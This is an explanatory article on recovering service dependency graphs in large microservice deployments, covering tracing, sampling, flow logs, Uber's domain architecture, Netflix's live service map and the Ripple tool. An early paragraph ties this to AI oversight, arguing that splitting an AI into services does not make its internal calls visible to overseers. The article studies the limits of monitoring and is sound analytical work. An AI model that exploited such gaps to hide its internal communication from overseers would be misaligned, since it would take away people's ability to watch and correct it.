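# Recovering actual service dependency graphs in large microservice deployments

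## What a service dependency graph is and how it can be recovered

Many large online systems, such as web search and video platforms, consist of hundreds or thousands of separate programs that call one another over a network. Each program, called a *service* or *microservice*, does one job, and its team can write, release and replace it without rebuilding the rest. A *service dependency graph* lists the services in such a system and records which ones call which others.

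Companies that run large microservice deployments report that they cannot list which services depend on which from what their staff know, even though every service has a name and accepts calls only through an interface that its developers have defined. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at TikTok, reports that no engineer fully knows every service and path that a request may involve. *From Silos to Service Topology* (Jain, Sukumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of thousands of support requests that Netflix engineers had filed over four years. A recurring question was "What are my upstream and downstream dependencies?", meaning which services call mine and which services mine calls. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described the same difficulty at Google, where an engineer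 investigating a slow web search may not know which services took part in it, because teams add and change services from week to week.

Some proposals for advanced AI, including one by the researcher Eric Drexler, would build it from many separate services instead of one general agent, partly in the hope that people could oversee it more easily. If the companies that run ordinary services cannot tell which services call which, then an overseer will not know this about an AI system just because it is split into parts.

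### An example with five services

A *call* is a request that one service sends to another, which usually replies. Sigelman and colleagues illustrate this with five servers. A user's request arrives at A, the front end. A calls B and C. B replies at once, but C has to call D and E before it can reply to A, which then answers the user.

The graph for this system has five services and four *edges*, or caller-to-callee links: A→B, A→C, C→D and C→E. Edges have a direction, so C depends on D but D does not depend on C. Repeated calls from one service to another count as a single edge.

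Five services allow 5 × 4 = 20 possible edges, of which this system has four. A thousand services allow 999,000, so even with a perfect list of the services, nearly all the work of recovering the graph remains.

### Calls that could happen, calls on paper, calls that happen

People use "dependency graph" to mean at least three things, and mixing them causes much confusion. The term can refer to every call that the code could make on some path through the program, the calls declared in design diagrams or configuration files, or the calls that occur in a given period.

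Suppose B calls E only when B's stored copy of some data is missing. Suppose also that the team's design document is a year old. It omits the call from C to E, which was added later, and still shows a call from B to D that the developers have since deleted. On an ordinary day, B's stored copy is in place, so B doesn't call E.

| Edge | The code permits it | The document declares it | It occurred on Tuesday |
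|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | yes | yes | yes |
| A→C | yes | yes | yes |
| C→D | yes | yes | yes |
| C→E | yes | no | yes |
| B→E | yes | no | no |
| B→D | no | yes | no |

Manglaras, Farkas and colleagues argue in *ModARO* (2026) that documentation falls out of step with the software because rapid, independent releases give developers little reason to maintain it. Even well-kept documentation tends to describe what the designers intended. It may leave out retries, fallbacks and background jobs, as Krasnovsky writes in *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025). Source code contains the paths that a request could take, but Dang and colleagues point out that it cannot establish which one a particular request took.

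The calls that services make also vary between recording periods. Krasnovsky repeatedly started the same demonstration web shop, recorded its traffic before any deliberate failures, and built a graph from each run. Every graph had 16 services, but the number of edges ranged from 22 to 30, with a median of 23. Each run probably exercised a slightly different set of paths. Sampling does not explain the variation, because the shop's default settings record every request.

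The right graph depends on the task. An engineer during an outage needs the calls that are happening now. An overseer who wants to know what the system can do also needs B→E, because B's stored copy will eventually go missing and B will then call E.

### Parts, edges and contents

A system is *legible* if an overseer can find out which parts exist, which parts call which, and what passes between them. An overseer can reach one of these levels of knowledge without reaching the next.

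The components of a system are usually easier to detect than the connections between them. *Comparison of Static Analysis Architecture Recovery Tools for Microservice Applications* (Schneider, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the use of tools such as Docker Compose and Kubernetes to start services, because their files name each service. Lists of components can still be incomplete, particularly when operators compile them from monitoring data. *TORAI* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults, uses the term "blind spots" for services that should appear in the records of requests but do not.

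Edges are harder to recover because services connect in many ways. A service may call another directly, leave a message in a queue for another to collect later, or contact a shared directory of services automatically, without any line in its business code that looks like a call.

An edge does not by itself show what data passes along it. Google's tracing system stored the name of the operation in each call but not the data. Sigelman and colleagues explain that the data might include information that some of the company's own engineers had no right to see. Records of network connections contain even less. According to Jain and colleagues, they show that one service connected to another but not whether it requested, say, the list of users or the list of orders. An overseer could thus have a perfect edge list without knowing whether C sends E a misspelled search term or a customer's card number.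 A complete list can also be hard to read, as Uber's dense call diagrams show.

### How to recover the edges

*Architecture recovery* means working out a system's structure from its code, configuration or behaviour. Evidence for the edges comes from three main sources.

*Static analysis* reads code and configuration without running the system. A tool might take the services' names from a deployment file, search each service's code for the functions that send network requests, and match the address in each request to a name. Manglaras and colleagues consider the individual steps fairly simple. The difficulty is that services in the same system use different languages and libraries, and companies often keep each service's code in its own repository, so a tool working in one repository finds only one end of a call. Static analysis also cannot establish which of the possible calls take place.

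The next source is *traces*. A trace records one request's path through the services it touched, and it depends on *instrumentation*, extra code that makes each service report what it does. When a request reaches A, the tracing software assigns it an identifier. A sends the identifier along with its calls to B and C, and C sends it on to D and E, a process called *context propagation*. Each service also records its own work in a *span*, with a pointer to the parent span that caused it. Krasnovsky turns traces into a graph by adding an edge from the parent span's service to the child span's service whenever the two services differ, then removing duplicate edges.

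Traces omit services that lack instrumentation, often old or third-party programs, and links where the identifier was lost along the way. A lost identifier is easy to overlook because nothing breaks. If C queues a task for E without the identifier, E still does the work, but its span looks like the start of a new request and C→E is missing from the record. Dang and colleagues add that ordinary tests pass in such cases because they check whether the work was done.

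*Network flow logs* record that one network address exchanged data with another at a given time. On Linux, operators can collect them in the operating system's kernel with a facility called eBPF, without changing the services. Trivedi and Pranava (2026), in *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF*, did so for a test system of 20 services, all of which appeared at the kernel level as identical Python programs. Their method makes two passes over the log. The first identifies each service by matching programs to the ports they answer on (a port is a numbered entry point on a machine). The second assigns each outgoing connection to the program that opened it. Three minutes of traffic gave 13,615 events and 32 edges. The result is encouraging, but Trivedi and Pranava wrote the test system themselves and drove it with steady traffic. They caution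 that real systems have many paths that run rarely, about which they have no evidence.

A flow log does not reliably identify the two ends of a call, because an *intermediary* such as a load balancer, gateway or proxy may stand between them. Address translation, in which a device on the route rewrites the traffic's addresses, causes the same problem. *Seeing Through NAT with Ripple* (Landau, Blanken and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two services in containers (isolated packages in which programs run) on different machines. Both containers can have the address 172.17.0.2, each machine rewrites addresses as traffic crosses its boundary, and the traffic does not carry the true addresses of both ends at any point on the route.

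Intermediaries can make it unclear which services exchange data. In Krasnovsky's web shop, the checkout service publishes orders to Kafka, a program that stores messages until other services collect them, and the accounting service reads them from Kafka. The graph has an edge from checkout to Kafka and another from Kafka to accounting. Both edges are correct, but when several services publish to Kafka and several others read from it, such edges don't show which services receive data from which publishers.

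### Precision and recall

A recovered graph can be wrong in two ways. A *missing edge* is a real call that the graph lacks, and a *false edge* is a call in the graph that does not occur. Researchers measure the two errors separately. Take a system with 10 real edges and a tool that reports 9, of which 8 are correct:

- *Precision* is the share of reported edges that are real: 8/9, or about 89%.
- *Recall* is the share of real edges that the tool reported: 8/10, or 80%.

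The tool has produced one false edge and missed two real ones. Many papers also give an *F1-score*, which combines precision and recall. Schneider and colleagues compute it as twice the number of correct items, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false items and the missing items. With eight correct edges, this gives 16/(16 + 1 + 2), or about 0.84.

Neither precision nor recall means much alone. A tool that reported all 20 possible edges among the five services above would have 100% recall but only 20% precision. Recall usually matters more for oversight, because investigators can check a reported edge and dismiss it but have no reason to look for one that is missing.

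Landau and colleagues found that a tool's precision and recall can depend heavily on the network it runs in. They tested several tools on a demonstration shop with 12 services and 16 dependencies. Caretta, which relies on the addresses in network traffic, scored 100% on both measures when services could reach each other directly, and zero on both when addresses were translated along the way. Coroot looks up the translations performed by the machines it runs on, but when an outside device did the translating, its precision fell to 46% and its recall to 19%. Landau and colleagues' own tool, Ripple, adds an identifier to the traffic itself and scored 100% on both measures in every test.

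Any such score also depends on the answer key. On a larger test application with 34 dependencies, Caretta and Coroot reported no false edges, yet both had a recall of only 79% even without address translation. Landau and colleagues explain that their key contained every relationship in the application's design, while the tools could detect only services that exchanged traffic during the test. These are two different graphs in the table above, so some of the "missing" edges were calls that never happened.

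Computing recall requires an independent and complete list of the real edges. A company generally has no such list for its live system, which is why it wanted a tool to recover the graph.

### How sampling hides rare calls

Tracing takes time and storage. When Sigelman and colleagues recorded every request on a web search cluster, the average response took 16.3% longer, whereas recording one request in 1,024 made no measurable difference. Operators therefore record only a fraction of requests, which is called *sampling*. In the common arrangement, which Zhang, Xie and colleagues describe in *The Benefit of Hindsight* (2022), the tracing software selects requests at random as they arrive and marks each one to show whether it should be recorded. Every later service records or skips the request according to that mark. The selection happens before anyone can know whether the request will do something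 unusual.

The chance of missing a rare call is easy to work out. Let *p* be the fraction of requests that the system records, and let *n* be the number of requests that make the call during the period. Each of them goes unrecorded with probability 1 − *p*. If the decisions are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that no trace contains the call is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Zhang and colleagues give 0.1% as the default rate in Jaeger, a widely used tracing system, and 0.001% as the rate in some production systems. Google's busiest services often used 0.01%. At these rates, the chance of never recording the call is:

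| Fraction recorded | Call occurs in 1,000 requests | In 10,000 | In 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | practically nil |
| 0.01% (*p* = 0.0001) | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.001% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

At *p* = 0.0001, a call that happens 1,000 times will probably not appear in any trace. It has to happen about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, and at 100,000 times it is almost certain to appear.

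Sigelman and colleagues were not very concerned about this, arguing that a notable pattern that appears once in a busy service will appear thousands of times, and that quiet services can record everything. The argument is good for finding out why searches are slow, but weaker for listing edges. In the table, a call that occurs thousands of times may well go unrecorded. A higher sampling rate for quiet services doesn't help capture a rare call inside a busy service, because that call is sampled at the busy service's low rate.

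The formula assumes that the system records each request independently and with the same probability, whether or not the request makes the rare call. This holds for the simplest form of sampling, but not where operators set different rates for different services or use tail sampling. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, the documentation of a widely used set of tracing tools, uses this term for collecting a whole trace before deciding whether to keep it. The software can then, for instance, keep every trace that contains an error. Under that rule, a rare call that tends to come with errors is much more likely to be recorded than the table suggests, but a rare call that succeeds without errors is not. If the service lacks instrumentation or drops the identifier, the edge stays missing even at *p* = 1.

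## Uber's dense call diagrams and its grouping of services into domains

Even after a company has recorded its edges, the resulting graph may be unreadable. When engineers draw every service in a large system, with a line between any two services where one calls the other, the lines merge into an almost solid disc or ball. Engineers nicknamed these drawings "death stars", after the spherical battle station in *Star Wars*. Uber published one in 2020 when it described how it was regrouping its services to make the system easier to understand.

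### Who drew the "death stars"

*An open-source benchmark suite for microservices and their hardware-software implications* (2019), a post on Adrian Colyer's blog, explains that call diagrams usually place each service on the circumference of a circle and draw a line for each interaction. The diagrams of Amazon, Netflix and Uber have separate origins, and the data behind some is clearer than the data behind others.

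In June 2016, Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, posted a diagram on Twitter of Amazon's system as of 2008. The post, which is linked in the forum thread *Undoing the Amazon Death Star link?*, does not include the source of the diagram's data. Netflix's diagram circulated in presentation slides next to similar ones of Twitter and the retailer Gilt Groupe. The slides credit the three pictures to two commercial monitoring products, AppDynamics and Boundary, and to Twitter's internal tools. Uber's diagram is the best documented. *Introducing Domain-Oriented Microservice Architecture* (Gluck, 2020) dates it to about mid-2018 and gives its source as Jaeger, the tracing system that Uber uses.

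The nickname's origin is unclear, but engineers were using it by 2016. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *An Open-Source Benchmark Suite for Cloud and IoT Microservices*, named their set of test applications DeathStarBench after these graphs. They cite two slide decks from 2016 by Adrian Cockcroft, who had worked at Netflix. Cockcroft (2016) wrote in another deck, *Microservices*, that "flow visualization is a big challenge".

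### What a dense diagram establishes

A death star shows that the system has many edges. A diagram drawn from monitoring data also suggests that the calls are known, since a tool had to record each edge before drawing it. People sometimes take it as proof that nobody knows what calls what, but the problem is that a viewer can't follow any one line. Spotify's *Software Visualization* (2022) similarly says that one diagram of the company's thousands of systems is technically possible but would be very hard to understand.

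A dense call diagram can still be incomplete, because it would look just as full if sampling or missing instrumentation had hidden an edge.

A black disc can also make the services look more connected than they are. If 2,200 services, roughly Uber's number in 2020, each called ten others, the drawing would have 22,000 lines and be unreadable, yet those lines would be less than 0.5% of the 4.8 million possible edges. Data from large companies suggests that such sparseness is normal. In *CRISP*, a paper on a performance tool at Uber, Zhang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2022) counted the callers of each *endpoint*, a single named operation that a service offers. Across a million traces, the average endpoint had slightly more than two distinct callers, although one had 620. *Complexity at Scale* (2025) also describes the dependency structure at Alibaba as sparse.

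The diagram doesn't show whether the system is badly built either. *Architecture at different levels of abstraction* (2018), a blog post, describes a training course where almost all the software architects condemned a tangled dependency map labelled "big ball of mud", the standard name for software without a clear structure. According to the post, the map looked much like the Netflix death star, which architects tended to admire. Any program that does a great deal has many internal connections, and splitting it into services turns some of them into network calls that a monitoring tool can draw.

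### A picture that engineers could use

In *Visually Analyzing Company-wide Software Service Dependencies* (2023), Baltes, Pfitzmann and colleagues describe a more practical drawing they built at the business software company SAP. It covers hundreds of services, from small microservices to large applications. The layout simulates physical forces, with services repelling one another and dependencies holding connected services together. Closely linked services form clusters, and services without dependencies drift to an outer ring. Colour shows one attribute at a time, such as the department responsible.

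The first version was useful for general questions. It showed two large clusters, which turned out to be services on SAP's older and newer cloud environments. It also showed services with missing data in grey, which exposed gaps in the company's records. Colleagues then asked for more specific views, so the team added filters for each end of a dependency and a way to reverse the direction from "requires" to "required by". Engineers could then list the services that still depended on something SAP planned to retire, and export the list for a report.

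The picture is drawn from dependencies that SAP's teams declare in a central database, and Baltes and colleagues do not compare it with network traffic. This matters most when a team wants to retire a service. A service in the outer ring may be unused, or its callers may never have declared that they need it, in which case they will fail when it is switched off. The study also has no timed tasks or comparison with other tools; the tool's builders describe how colleagues used it. It is good evidence that filters can make a graph of hundreds of services usable, but it does not establish how accurate the graph was.

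### Uber's domains, layers and gateways

Uber changed the system itself by grouping its services into domains. According to Gluck, the company had two main programs in 2012 and 2013 and split them up so that teams could release their work independently. By 2020 it had about 2,200 "critical" microservices. Gluck credits the split with much of Uber's growth but says the system became hard to understand. Calls ran many layers deep, and a delay in one distant service could slow everything that depended on it. In one example Gluck gives, engineers had to work through around 50 services belonging to 12 teams to find the root cause of a problem. Gluck writes that it is impossible to see what is happening without the right tools.

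Ownership had also become less clear. Building a simple feature often required work across several teams' services, and teams had begun writing code in one another's services and releasing those services for their owners. Some services that looked independent had to be released together.

Uber's remedy, Domain-Oriented Microservice Architecture, has three main parts:

- A *domain* is a group of services with related functions, such as calculating fares or matching riders with drivers. It can contain one service or dozens.
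- A *layer* is a group of domains. Uber has five layers, from general infrastructure at the bottom to the services that face the outside world at the top, and each may depend only on those beneath it.
- A *gateway* is a domain's single entry point. Services elsewhere call the gateway instead of the services behind it.

Uber sorted its 2,200 services into 70 domains and had implemented about half of the domains by July 2020. Its mapping organisation, for example, has 80 services in three domains, behind three gateways. A map of 70 domains has at most 4,830 directed edges, about a thousandth of the number possible between 2,200 services.

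Engineers can use the layers to quickly judge which services a failure could affect, since a failure in a low layer can spread to everything above it. The layers also define which calls services should make. Monzo and Google have gone further, with binding lists of permitted calls.

### What a gateway does to the edges

Suppose that a fares domain contains four services and that six services elsewhere each call all four. That makes 6 × 4 = 24 edges. The change to a gateway then goes as follows:

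1. The fares team writes a gateway that offers everything outsiders need from the four services.
2. Each outside team replaces its four calls with a single call to the gateway.
3. When a request arrives, the gateway calls whichever of the four services it needs and combines their replies.

Six edges now lead into the gateway and four lead out of it, making 10 in total. In general, if *m* outside services each call all *k* services in a domain, a gateway replaces *m* × *k* edges with *m* + *k*. The saving depends on how many direct edges there were beforehand. If each of the six had called only one of the four, the gateway would have raised the number of edges from 6 to 10.

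| Calls before the change | Edges without a gateway | Edges with a gateway | Edges on a map that shows the domain as one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each outside service calls all four | 24 | 10 | 6 |
| Each outside service calls one | 6 | 10 | 6 |

In the tangled case, the real graph does become simpler, because 10 calls replace 24 direct ones. A map of domains shows only 6 of those 10, because it hides the gateway's calls to the four services. It also hides any calls the services make to one another.

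Gateways also remove some information from the full graph. Suppose only one of the six outside services, the one that prints receipts, needs the discounts service inside the domain. Before the change, a single edge recorded this. Afterwards, all six services call the gateway and the gateway calls discounts, so the graph no longer shows which of the six use discounts. Kafka caused the same problem in Krasnovsky's web shop. A trace can resolve it if the gateway passes on the request's identifier.

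Domains were useful to Uber's developers largely because they hid the services inside them. Gluck reports that half of Uber's microservices turned over every year and a half, and each replacement could force other teams to rewrite their calls. With a gateway in place, a team can replace the services behind it without disturbing its callers. Uber rewrote two of its largest platforms behind gateways, each with hundreds of services depending on it. Gluck also reports that platforms cut the time needed to connect a new feature by 25 to 50%. These are the company's own early figures, and they measure developers' effort rather than whether anyone could list the edges more accurately.

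The design also makes the contents of calls harder to inspect. Uber lets teams attach arbitrary data to a request, and the central service stores that data or passes it along without decoding it. This keeps one team's details out of another team's code, but the central service's interface shows only a field that can hold anything. An investigator has to read the team's own code to learn what the field holds.

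### Reducing traces to the calls that cause delay

Individual requests were hard to follow even with gateways. In a dataset of more than a million Uber traces, Zhang, Ramanathan and colleagues found an average of 112 spans per trace and a maximum of 275,000. Their tool, CRISP, reduces each trace to its *critical path*, the chain of work that determines how long the request takes.

The five services from the first section can illustrate this. Suppose that A receives a request, works for 10 milliseconds, and then calls B and C at the same time. B replies after 20 milliseconds. C works for 10 milliseconds and then calls D and E at the same time. D takes 30 milliseconds and E takes 60. C then spends 10 milliseconds on its reply, A spends another 10 on its own, and the request finishes after a total of 100 milliseconds.

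CRISP works backwards from the end. A's last call to return was to C, so the path enters C. C's last call to return was to E, so the path enters E. B and D finished while their callers were still waiting for slower calls, so CRISP discards them. The 100 milliseconds divide into 20 for A, 20 for C and 60 for E. Making B faster would not reduce the total, but making E faster would, until E took less than 30 milliseconds and D became the bottleneck.

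The tool then combines the paths from many traces into charts. An analysis of 100,000 traces of the operation that creates an order at Uber showed that a check for fraud and payment risk accounted for about 68% of the typical response time. It also showed two calls that ran one after the other unnecessarily. In another operation, which tells drivers what to do next, a call to one dependency was absent from requests of typical duration but took up 47% of the time in slow ones.

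CRISP suits its purpose because it discards most of the graph. In the example it drops A→B and C→D, half of the edges, and it would do so even if D received customers' card numbers. It also merges repeated calls and discards their order. In rare cases, the clocks on two machines disagree so much that a call seems to fall entirely outside the request that caused it, and CRISP drops that call and everything beneath it. Uber still has the full traces and runs separate programs that build dependency graphs from them, so it can recover an edge that CRISP leaves out if a trace recorded it.

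Uber's tracing software adjusts its sampling rate so that each external entry point yields a roughly constant number of traces. Zhang, Ramanathan and colleagues tested whether sample size matters by computing critical paths from a million traces and from random subsets of 100,000 and 10,000. The top 20 services were essentially the same each time. This suggests that the smaller samples are adequate for performance work, though rare calls can still be missing from them.

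In *CRISP*, a company blog post on the tool, Chabbi, Zhang and Ramanathan (2021) write that most Uber services have tracing, so they can collect a "reliable dependency graph" for a given request. This claim covers only one request at a time. Services without tracing may be missing from the graph, and the post gives no figure for recall.

Uber's published counts of its services and endpoints are hard to compare. The post gave nearly 100,000 operations, while the paper eight months later counted about 40,000 endpoints in about 4,000 services. Different definitions may explain the gap. Gluck's earlier figure of 2,200 services covered only those Uber considered critical. The 2022 figures are also old for a system that changes so fast. If services have continued to turn over at the rate Gluck reported, only about one in eight of those running in mid-2022 would remain in late 2026. A company with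 that much turnover needs a map that updates itself, like the live one Netflix now runs, described in InfoQ's *How Netflix Maps Thousands of Microservices in Real-Time* (2026).

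## Netflix's live map from network traffic, metrics and traces

Netflix built a map of its thousands of microservices in response to four years of support requests, which Jain and colleagues reviewed in *From Silos to Service Topology*. Engineers asked what their services depended on, whether a failure had started in their own service or in one it called, which services a maintenance shutdown would affect, and what had recently changed along the path of a call. Some also asked why the monitoring tools listed a service as "Unknown".

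Netflix already had plenty of monitoring data, but engineers had to piece it together themselves, sometimes during an outage. The company had tried third-party graph databases, vendors' products and several prototypes. It learned that a map a few hours old was useless, because teams release new versions several times a day. Jain and colleagues also concluded that "incomplete or incorrect dependency information is worse than no information", because it misleads engineers during an incident. Netflix's own network records fell well short of that standard until a redesign described in April 2025.

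### How a flow gets the wrong name

A network flow log identifies the two ends of a connection by their addresses, but services at Netflix do not keep an address for long. Xu's *How Netflix Tracks IP Addresses within AWS* reports a talk by the Netflix engineer Donavan Fritz, who compared addresses to tokens in a bucket. A program takes one when it starts and returns it when it stops, after which another program may take it. An address therefore identifies a service only together with a time. Fritz's team was building a system that checked Amazon's and Netflix's records at regular intervals and published every change.

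A tracking service of this kind, called Sonar, later supplied the names for Netflix's flow logs. *How Netflix Accurately Attributes eBPF Flow Logs* (2025), a post on Netflix's engineering blog, explains how late notices led to errors. With invented times and an invented address, the sequence is:

1. At 10:00, service X stops and service Y takes over its address, 10.0.0.7.
2. At 10:05, Zuul calls Y at that address. Zuul is the gateway that receives all outside requests to Netflix's cloud.
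3. The program that labels the flows looks up 10.0.0.7. It has not yet received the notice, so it records a call from Zuul to X.
4. At 10:12 the notice arrives, too late for that flow.

The log now records this call as a false edge, Zuul→X, instead of the real one, Zuul→Y. Netflix tried waiting 15 minutes before labelling each flow. That would have been long enough here, but not if the notice had taken 20 minutes, and it made all the data 15 minutes old. About 40% of the dependencies that the old system reported for Zuul were wrong.

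That figure is a share of dependencies. The share of mislabelled flows may have been far smaller, because one wrong label is enough to create a false dependency and correct labels don't remove it. For example, if Zuul calls 60 services over a million connections and the system attributes 40 of those connections to 40 different services that Zuul never calls, the log will contain 100 dependencies, 40 of them false, even though 99.996% of the connections are labelled correctly.

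### Address ownership by time range

The repair starts with the local end of each connection, which is easy to identify. Netflix runs a program called FlowExporter on each machine to record connections over TCP, the protocol that carries most calls between services. On an ordinary virtual machine, FlowExporter identifies the local service from a certificate that Netflix installs at start-up. On a machine with many containers, it uses a table that Netflix's container software fills in as each container starts. Every record therefore contains the local address, the local service and the connection's start and end times.

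FlowExporter sends these records once a minute to FlowCollector, a group of central servers, which uses them to work out who held each address and when. In the example above:

1. Y's machine reports a connection that lasted from 10:03 to 10:06. FlowCollector notes that 10.0.0.7 belonged to Y during that period.
2. Zuul's machine reports a connection to 10.0.0.7 that began at 10:05.
3. FlowCollector holds Zuul's record for a minute, so that reports from other machines have time to arrive.
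4. It looks for a period of ownership of 10.0.0.7 that includes 10:05, finds Y, and records Zuul→Y.

If no period fits, FlowCollector tries again after a delay. If that also fails, it leaves the remote end of the flow unnamed. Netflix accepts a small percentage of unnamed flows but no wrong names. A lost report now tends to leave a flow unnamed, whereas a late notice used to give it the wrong name. The method needs accurate clocks, and Amazon's time service keeps the clocks on Netflix's machines accurate to within a millisecond. It needs only 30 servers to label five million flows a second.

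Netflix still uses Sonar for the addresses of Amazon's load balancers, because it cannot install FlowExporter on them. Those addresses rarely change, so late notices seldom cause problems.

To check the new method, engineers compared the flow logs with Zuul's routing configuration, which lists the services that Zuul can send requests to. Over two weeks they found no wrong names. Given the earlier 40%, this is strong evidence that the repair worked for Zuul. But Netflix could run the check only because this file gave it Zuul's true edges, and most services have no such file. The published result also covers false edges but not recall. Because the check only compares two lists of services, it could miss some false labels too. If Zuul's configuration includes both X and Y, a flow credited to X instead of Y would pass, and Zuul has an unusually large number of legitimate destinations.

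### Three graphs and their union

Service Topology, the map that Jain and colleagues describe, combines the flow logs with traces and with the metrics that instrumented services emit about the calls they make, such as how many failed and how long they took. Netflix builds a separate graph from each source.

| Graph | Source | What it contributes | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Flow logs | Connections by services with or without instrumentation | The operation that the caller requested |
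| Application | Metrics | Operations, error rates and response times | Calls by services that emit no metrics |
| Request | Traces | The path of a request through several services | Rare calls that sampling skipped |

Engineers can view one graph at a time or all of them combined. The combined view shows every service and edge that appears in at least one graph, along with the details from each source.

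Taking the union of the graphs adds missing edges but also keeps false ones. In a system with 10 real edges, for example, the network graph might have nine of them plus one false edge, while the request graph has six real edges, including the one the network graph lacks. The union has all 10 real edges and the false one. Keeping only the edges found in both graphs would remove the false edge but leave just five of the real ones. For a company whose services are not all instrumented, the union is the sensible choice. Engineers can still see which sources an edge came from, though an edge found only in the network graph is hard to interpret because the caller may lack instrumentation or the label may be wrong.

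Jain and colleagues report no precision or recall for the combined map. The map is also hard to compare with others, because InfoQ found no other company that had published in similar detail about a live map of this size.

### Seven graphs behind one load balancer

When one service calls another through a load balancer, flow logs record two separate connections, one from the caller to the balancer and one from the balancer to the callee. Engineers want the direct edge between the two services, so Netflix processes the flows in three stages. The first groups the records into five-minute windows, the second replaces pairs of connections with direct edges, and the third adds information such as each service's owner and health, then stores the result.

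*Building Service Topology at Scale* (2026), Netflix's follow-up post, says an earlier design had only two stages. To resolve an intermediary, the system has to bring all of the intermediary's flows together on one machine. InfoQ's *How Netflix Scaled Its Real-Time Service Map* reports that some machines received up to 100 times the typical traffic while also doing the work of the final stage, so Netflix separated the two jobs. If the database falls behind, the records now wait in Kafka until it catches up, so heavy load delays the map but does not remove edges from it.

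Bringing the flows together does not always reveal who called whom. Suppose services P and Q both send requests to one load balancer, which forwards requests to services R and S. The log contains four hops:

- P to the balancer
- Q to the balancer
- the balancer to R
- the balancer to S

R's requests may have come from P, from Q or from both, and the same is true of S. That gives 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. Two of them are impossible, because they have one caller sending all the requests while the other, which also contacted the balancer, sends none. Seven graphs remain:

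| Direct edges | Graphs that fit the four hops |
|---|---|
| Two | P→R and Q→S, or P→S and Q→R |
| Three | Any three of P→R, P→S, Q→R and Q→S (four graphs) |
| Four | All of them |

The number of graphs that fit the hops rises steeply, to 265 with three callers and three callees and to 41,503 with four of each. The count assumes that the balancer forwards something from every caller and contacts R and S only on a caller's behalf. Many balancers also contact services to check that they are running, which makes more graphs possible.

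If only one service is behind the balancer, every caller must be calling that service, so an operator can avoid the ambiguity by giving each service its own balancer. The ambiguity is harder to avoid with API gateways, such as those in front of Uber's domains, because they exist to offer many services through one entrance.

Jain and colleagues write that the second stage combines an intermediary's incoming and outgoing flows, but they don't give the rule for matching them when several callers and callees share it. The simplest rule would connect every caller to every callee. If the true edges were P→R and Q→S, it would find both but add two false ones, giving 100% recall and 50% precision. Timing and volume might help. If P uploads a large file and the load balancer immediately sends a similar amount of data to R, P→R is a good guess. But many similar requests overlap on a busy balancer,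 and it may send several callers' requests over one persistent connection.

The other two sources could resolve this ambiguity. Suppose P's metrics show that it called only R. Then Q must have called S, because no other service could have, and Q may also have called R. One service's metrics have thus reduced seven candidates to two. But the engineers must use the metrics to remove edges from the network graph. If that graph already contains all four edges, adding the metrics by union leaves the false edge P→S in place.

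### Whether the network graph is complete

The flow logs cover far more than the other sources because they include services that have no instrumentation. Several kinds of dependency can still be absent, although Jain and colleagues write that thanks to the network flows "we don't miss anything".

Nameless flows are the least serious gap, as long as they occur at random. If 1% of flows are nameless, independently of one another, an edge with one connection has a 1% chance of being missing, and an edge with three has a one in a million chance. If so, Netflix's tolerance for such flows is reasonable. But some failures affect every connection to the same place. Netflix cannot run FlowExporter on an outside company's service or a database that Amazon manages, so it needs another source for the name. If that source lacks the address, all connections to it stay nameless.

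FlowExporter watches TCP, so it does not record exchanges over UDP, a simpler protocol that sends data without first setting up a connection. It also writes a record only when a connection closes. If two services kept a connection open all day, the flow log would not show it until the end of the day, although metrics or traces might show the edge sooner.

Rare calls are a more basic problem. In the five-service example, B connects to E only when B's stored copy is missing, so the map has no edge between them until that happens. The edge then gradually disappears because Netflix's map drops dependencies that services have stopped using. Engineers can query past versions of the map to find a call that occurred within the period they search, but they won't find a fallback that has never run.

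Message queues hide dependencies even when traffic is heavy. As in Krasnovsky's web shop, the services on either side of Kafka connect only to Kafka. Jain and colleagues list load balancers, gateways and proxies among the intermediaries they resolve, but not queues. Treating Kafka as another intermediary would create a worse version of the shared load balancer's ambiguity. Publishers and consumers both open connections to Kafka, so the direction of a connection does not show which services send messages and which receive them.

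These missing edges affect some of Netflix's uses of the map. One team queries it automatically to verify that the services needed for live broadcasts, and everything they depend on, have a suitable reliability rating. If a broadcast service has a poorly rated dependency and the map lacks that edge, the check still passes. A gap is worse than a wrong name for someone checking that a dangerous dependency does not exist, though an engineer in an outage may prefer the gap because a wrong name would send them to the wrong team.

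### Identifiers that survive address translation

Netflix can name both ends of a connection partly because it controls the machines at both ends and the addresses between them. Landau and colleagues designed Ripple for networks where devices along the way rewrite the addresses. Ripple runs an agent on every machine and works as follows:

1. The operator chooses a program to start from.
2. When that program sends data over a TCP connection, the agent adds a 16-byte identifier to one packet. It puts the identifier in a part of the packet's header reserved for optional extensions, and leaves the data alone.
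3. Devices on the route may change the addresses, but they normally pass the extension on.
4. The agent on the receiving machine reads the identifier and finds out which program takes the data from that connection. The two programs form an edge.
5. The agent adds the receiving program to its list, so discovery continues from there.

Ripple needs only one marked packet per connection, and it works with encrypted traffic because the identifier is outside the encrypted data. A machine without an agent ignores the extension. Some security devices remove the extension, but Landau and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which this happened on only 29 of 103,000 network paths.

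Besides the demonstration shop, Landau and colleagues tested the tools on a social network with 21 services and 25 dependencies and a media site with 29 services and 34 dependencies. They ran each application with direct addresses, with translation on the machines themselves, and with further translation by an outside device. DeepFlow, which joined Caretta and Coroot in the comparison, infers dependencies from the timing and content of network traffic. The tools' recall was:

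| Tool | Social network: direct / on machines / outside | Media site: direct / on machines / outside |
|---|---|---|
| Caretta | 100% / 0% / 0% | 79% / 0% / 0% |
| Coroot | 100% / 88% / 0% | 79% / 79% / 9% |
| DeepFlow | 52% / 0% / 0% | 53% / 0% / 0% |
| Ripple | 100% / 100% / 100% | 71% / 71% / 71% |

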